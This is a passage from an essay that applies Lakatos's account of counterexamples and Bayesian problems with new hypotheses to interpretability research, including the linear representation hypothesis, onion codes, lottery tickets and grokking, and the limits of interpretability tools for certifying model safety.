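The most basic difficulty is that an exception may suggest a hypothesis nobody had considered. Aronowitz explains in *The Problem of New Theories* that this is hard for Bayesians to handle because Bayes' rule removes possibilities and redistributes confidence among the rest, but has no step for adding a new one.

The onion code is an example. Before proposing it, the researchers had considered that the network might store each position, or each pair of symbols, in its own linear subspace. A careful Bayesian might have given these ideas probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and kept 0.1 for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. Someone who then thinks of the onion code can give it part of that 0.1. But Aronowitz notes that it is hard to say how much probability a catch-all should have. It is just as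 hard to say what a catch-all predicts, and the calculation for the strict claim depended on such a prediction. The 0.60 was the probability of a convincing report if the claim is false, which covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of.

Another proposal, reverse Bayesianism, allows new hypotheses without a catch-all, as long as the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. In the example, positions would remain twice as likely as pairs. Steele and Stefánsson object that a new idea can reasonably change those ratios. The Othello network supports their objection. While researchers described the discs only as black or white, the failure of linear probes strongly favoured a non-linear board over a linear one. The thought that the network might classify discs as "mine" and "yours" should have made a linear board more credible relative to a non-linear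 one, before anyone trained a new probe.

Evidence that researchers already had poses a related problem. In 1915 Einstein realised that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. This rightly increased his confidence in the theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the usual Bayesian rule does not allow the increase, because he had learned no new data. In the GRU study, the slowly closing gates suggested the onion code, so it is unclear how much they also support it. The later interventions and the probe that peeled off one symbol at a time do not have this problem, because the researchers ran them after stating the hypothesis, and the results could have contradicted it.

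## When is it legitimate to narrow a claim after a counterexample?

Researchers can legitimately narrow a claim after a counterexample if they can explain why the original claim failed and if the new version leads to a prediction that could still be wrong. Otherwise the change may only protect the claim from criticism. Even a legitimate change can leave the claim too weak to support the methods researchers built on it.

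### Exceptions to Euler's formula

The best-known study of such changes concerns geometry. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, follows an imaginary class that discusses Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2

V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

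The teacher offers a proof in which we imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. We cut out one face, stretch the rest flat on the blackboard and draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. We then remove the triangles one by one, in an order that also leaves the total unchanged. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and adding back the missing face makes 2.

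A student objects that a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student replies that a polyhedron is a surface, so this is two polyhedra, one inside the other. Lakatos calls this move monster-barring, because it redefines a term to keep an awkward case out. Every further exception then needs another definition. A square picture frame with 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, for example, gives 0. Eventually a student sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula. According to a footnote, a mathematician had seriously proposed this in 1860.

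A third student accepts the exceptions and lists them, so the formula now applies to all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. Two pyramids that share an edge give 3, so the student excludes "multiple structure" as well. But a small cube on top of a larger one also gives 3, and it has none of the excluded properties. The student could retreat to convex polyhedra, which have no dents, but Lakatos points out that this leaves out many solids that obey the formula. Excluding tunnels also leaves out solids that obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces and therefore obeys the formula.

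Another response is to describe the exception differently. If the faces of a solid made of 12 five-pointed stars are the stars, then corners minus edges plus faces is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. If the faces are the visible triangles, the solid has 32 corners, 90 edges and 60 faces, which gives 2. The French mathematician Louis Poinsot counted stars in 1809 and only triangles in 1858. A student asks why anyone should accept only the description that saves the formula. The same question arose for the Othello network, where interventions gave an independent reason to accept the new description.

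The teacher prefers to find the step of the proof that fails and make it a condition of the formula, which Lakatos calls lemma-incorporation. A picture frame cannot be stretched flat after one face is removed, so the teacher restricts the formula to polyhedra that can. The small cube on the larger one meets this condition but fails at the next step, because the face around the small cube's base is a ring, and one diagonal does not cut a ring in two. The teacher therefore adds a second condition, that a diagonal must divide any face it crosses. The philosopher Gregory Currie describes the change as replacing "every P is Q" with "every P′ is Q", where P′ contains the premises of the proof.

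These conditions explain why the exceptions occur, which a list of exceptions does not. They also led to a useful category. *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009) notes that the formula turned out to pick out the polyhedra equivalent to a sphere. Mathematicians eventually found a more general formula. For a connected surface whose faces have no holes, V − E + F is 2 minus twice the number of tunnels. The picture frame has one tunnel, so the new formula predicts its total of 0.

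Claims about neural networks often come with an explanation, though rarely a proof, so after a counterexample researchers can look for the part of the explanation that failed. "Winning tickets exist except in large networks" would only list an exception. Frankle and colleagues instead found that the search for tickets failed when early training was unstable, a condition they could measure separately.

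### Progressive and degenerating revisions

In 1970 Lakatos proposed a test for the empirical sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he applied it to a research programme, meaning a series of theories with a shared core, instead of a single theory. When a prediction fails, researchers usually keep the core and change an auxiliary assumption. The programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and at least some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions fail.

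Lakatos's example of progress was Newton's theory, which Edmond Halley used to predict 72 years ahead when and where a comet would return. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose supporters explained each failed prediction after the event. A prediction counts as new only if rival theories do not also make it.

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) uses this test to judge the use of neural networks as models of the brain, and describes degenerating programmes as often confirming very similar ideas again and again. By that standard, one more linear feature of a familiar kind would be little evidence of progress for the linear representation hypothesis.

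In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah revised that hypothesis and recommended *Proofs and Refutations* because it shows how productive changing definitions can be. He was not at all confident that his new definition would last.

### The four revisions compared

| Dispute | Original claim | Exception | Revision | New prediction | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear representations | Every feature is one direction | Circles for days and months | Features can have several dimensions but must add and scale | A weaker feature keeps its shape and shrinks towards a centre | Partly. Some circles fit, but onion codes do not |
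| Universality | Similar networks learn the same circuits | The Pizza | Networks share a more abstract algorithm | The number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus | Yes, but it fails in networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings |
| Lottery tickets | Sparse subnetworks can match the full network from its initial weights | Failed searches in larger networks | Sparse subnetworks can match it from weights early in training | More stable training makes tickets findable at step 0 | Yes in ResNet-20, weakly in ResNet-50 |
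| Grokking | The weight norm has to fall to a certain value | Grokking while the norm rises | The norm affects how long grokking takes | Holding the norm higher lengthens the delay | Yes, in networks without normalization layers |

The last column is debatable in every row. For linear representations, Olah's definition does add content, because it includes a rule about how a circle changes as the feature gets weaker, and accommodating the circle did not require one. Elhage and colleagues had also promised in 2022 an appendix on how their definition extended to features with several dimensions, though they never published it. So the idea was not invented to answer the circles, but readers could not have known what it would permit.

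The cone in GPT-2 and the angle experiments in Mistral 7B come from the study that prompted the revision, so they are weak evidence that the revision can predict anything new. The onion code, published a month after the revision, conflicts with it. Someone could limit the revision to large language models, but would then need to explain why these models differ from GRUs. A better test would be to choose a circular feature that nobody has examined, predict how it changes as the text expresses it more weakly, and then measure the change.

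The revision of universality is partly progressive, because its prediction about the number of frequencies could have failed. The fact that the theorem about approximate cosets covers both the Clock and the Pizza doesn't count in the revision's favor, since the theorem would cover either in any case. McCracken and colleagues cannot explain why networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings are an exception, so for now excluding them is like excluding polyhedra with tunnels.

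The core of the original lottery ticket claim is unclear. If it was that dense networks contain small subnetworks that train well, the revision keeps it and adds a condition. If it was that the random initial weights make those subnetworks succeed, the revision abandons it. Either way, the link to stability passed a real test in ResNet-20, but the evidence from ResNet-50 is too weak to show that the link holds in large networks.

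The revised claim about grokking has the most direct test, because researchers changed the norm and kept the rest of the training the same. But the lazy training explanation predicts the same result, so under Lakatos's rule about rivals, the experiment supports the claim that the norm matters without favouring one explanation of why.

### How much tolerance is reasonable?

Lakatos thought that all theories are "born refuted". Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the sun, published in 1543, implied that nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones during the year. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, because it was too small for earlier telescopes. Astronomers would have been wrong to abandon the theory because they couldn't detect the shift.

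Lakatos's own judgements also show the danger of giving up too soon. In the 1970s he encouraged a paper by Peter Urbach arguing that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large IQ differences between generations that heredity could not explain.

A flawed idea can also lead to discoveries. Olah wrote that "imperfect theories and frames can still be productive", and the linear representation hypothesis is an example. It encouraged researchers to build sparse autoencoders, and they used one to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues describe how strengthening that direction made the model write about the bridge. This finding would hold even if some features were not linear.

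The argument against tolerance is that a claim compatible with every result doesn't help predict the next one. For example, someone who defends linear representations by retreating to the weak version of the claim cannot then rely on the strong version to justify a method.

Lakatos's test does not settle when to stop tolerating a research programme. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) points out that he set no time limit for confirming new predictions, so it can be impossible to tell whether a programme has degenerated or is only progressing slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that he thought a degenerating programme could recover.

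The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate studying a claim from relying on it. A researcher who keeps studying a doubtful claim may waste some effort but may also discover something. But someone who uses the claim to declare a model safe needs evidence that it holds in that model now, even if later research might vindicate it.

### How an exception affects methods

An exception to a claim can weaken work that relies on the claim, even if that work never mentions the exception. Lee and colleagues' survey lists 38 papers that assume the linear representation hypothesis to justify a method such as a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector (which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour). Another five papers derive theoretical results from the hypothesis.

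The counterexample most directly affects the five theoretical papers. If the hypothesis is false for a given model, feature and layer, results that depend on it no longer apply there. Lee and colleagues conclude that the findings of the 38 methods papers remain valid as observations about particular models and datasets, but that the justification for the method becomes weaker if nobody has tested the assumption.

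Suppose a team adds a vector to a model's activations and the model's film reviews become more positive. That result stands whether or not other features are linear. The same method is less certain to work for another feature or in another layer, because the team relied on the hypothesis that features are linear to extend it there. Lee and colleagues warn that citing evidence from unrelated features or layers can create the illusion that theory supports a method.

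Negative results depend on the hypothesis even more. When a linear probe finds no trace of a property, we can conclude that the model does not represent it only if the model would have represented it linearly. In the onion study, for example, someone who trusted the linear probe would have concluded that the small GRUs remembered almost nothing of the sequences they could repeat.

Some linear methods have a separate justification. Lee and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from a model's activations. Hewitt and Manning chose a linear probe because a more powerful one might have learned grammar on its own instead of revealing what the model had learned. Onion codes don't weaken that reason, although a linear probe could miss them.

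### The argument from safety

Csordás and colleagues worry that interpretability is quickly settling on methods that can find only linear structure. They argue that researchers have to analyse models in an "unbiased and open-minded way" if they are to certify models as safe and detect dangerous mechanisms before they cause harm, as much of the field hopes to do. Their counterexample came from a small network, but the task was also very simple, and they think very large networks with very complex tasks may find non-linear solutions too.

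The argument is stronger for certifying a model than for detecting problems. Suppose a model contains ten dangerous mechanisms, and a linear tool has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The tool will almost certainly find at least one, which is enough to show that the model is unsafe. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A claim that is true of most features can therefore justify using a tool to look for problems, but not concluding that none remain.

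Researchers would have to propose specific non-linear forms, such as the onion code, and test for each one. Simply using more flexible tools would not be enough, because unrestricted non-linear maps can make it look as if a mechanism exists when it does not.

### Norms for researchers and readers

Anyone who makes a broad claim should say in advance what would count against it. Lee and colleagues' definition shows what to specify for linear representations. If an exception appears, the claimant should print the old and new wording together, explain which assumption failed, and name a prediction whose result they do not yet know. Lakatos allowed researchers to put a problem into "temporary, ad hoc quarantine" while they continued their work, which is reasonable as long as they list the problem openly. If the new claim no longer supports the conclusions people drew from the old one, it needs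 a new name, as when Frankle and colleagues replaced "winning" with "matching" subnetworks.

Researchers who report a counterexample should state exactly which version of the claim it contradicts, as Engels and colleagues eventually did by changing their title. They should also report how many settings they tried and what makes the counterexample disappear. The limitations section of Csordás and colleagues' paper is a good model because it separates what they found in small GRUs from what they only suspect about other networks.

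If the evidence for a revised claim is older than the revision, the claimant may have chosen the new wording to fit it, so readers should check which came first. When a paper cites a broad claim to justify a method, readers should also check which version of the claim the method requires. A steering vector requires one direction that works in one place, whereas a search for every dangerous feature requires something close to the strong version.

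The standard for narrowing a claim should be higher when the claim supports an assurance that nothing was missed. In ordinary research, it is reasonable to set aside an unexplained exception from a very different setting. Anyone giving such an assurance, however, should have to show that the exception does not arise in the model in question. One way is to train copies of the model to contain known mechanisms, including non-linear ones, and check whether the tool finds them without being given their locations. This still tests only the kinds of mechanism that someone thought to include.

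An assurance that a model contains nothing dangerous also assumes that the search found all of the model's features, not only that those features are linear. Anthropic's update describes a sparse autoencoder that found 13 million features in a version of Claude, including features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco. The model also contained information about individual coffee shops there, and Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. He inferred that there are probably at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder had found, and that it may be practically impossible to find the rarest ones. Even if every feature were linear, a search of those 13 million could not show that the model contained nothing dangerous.
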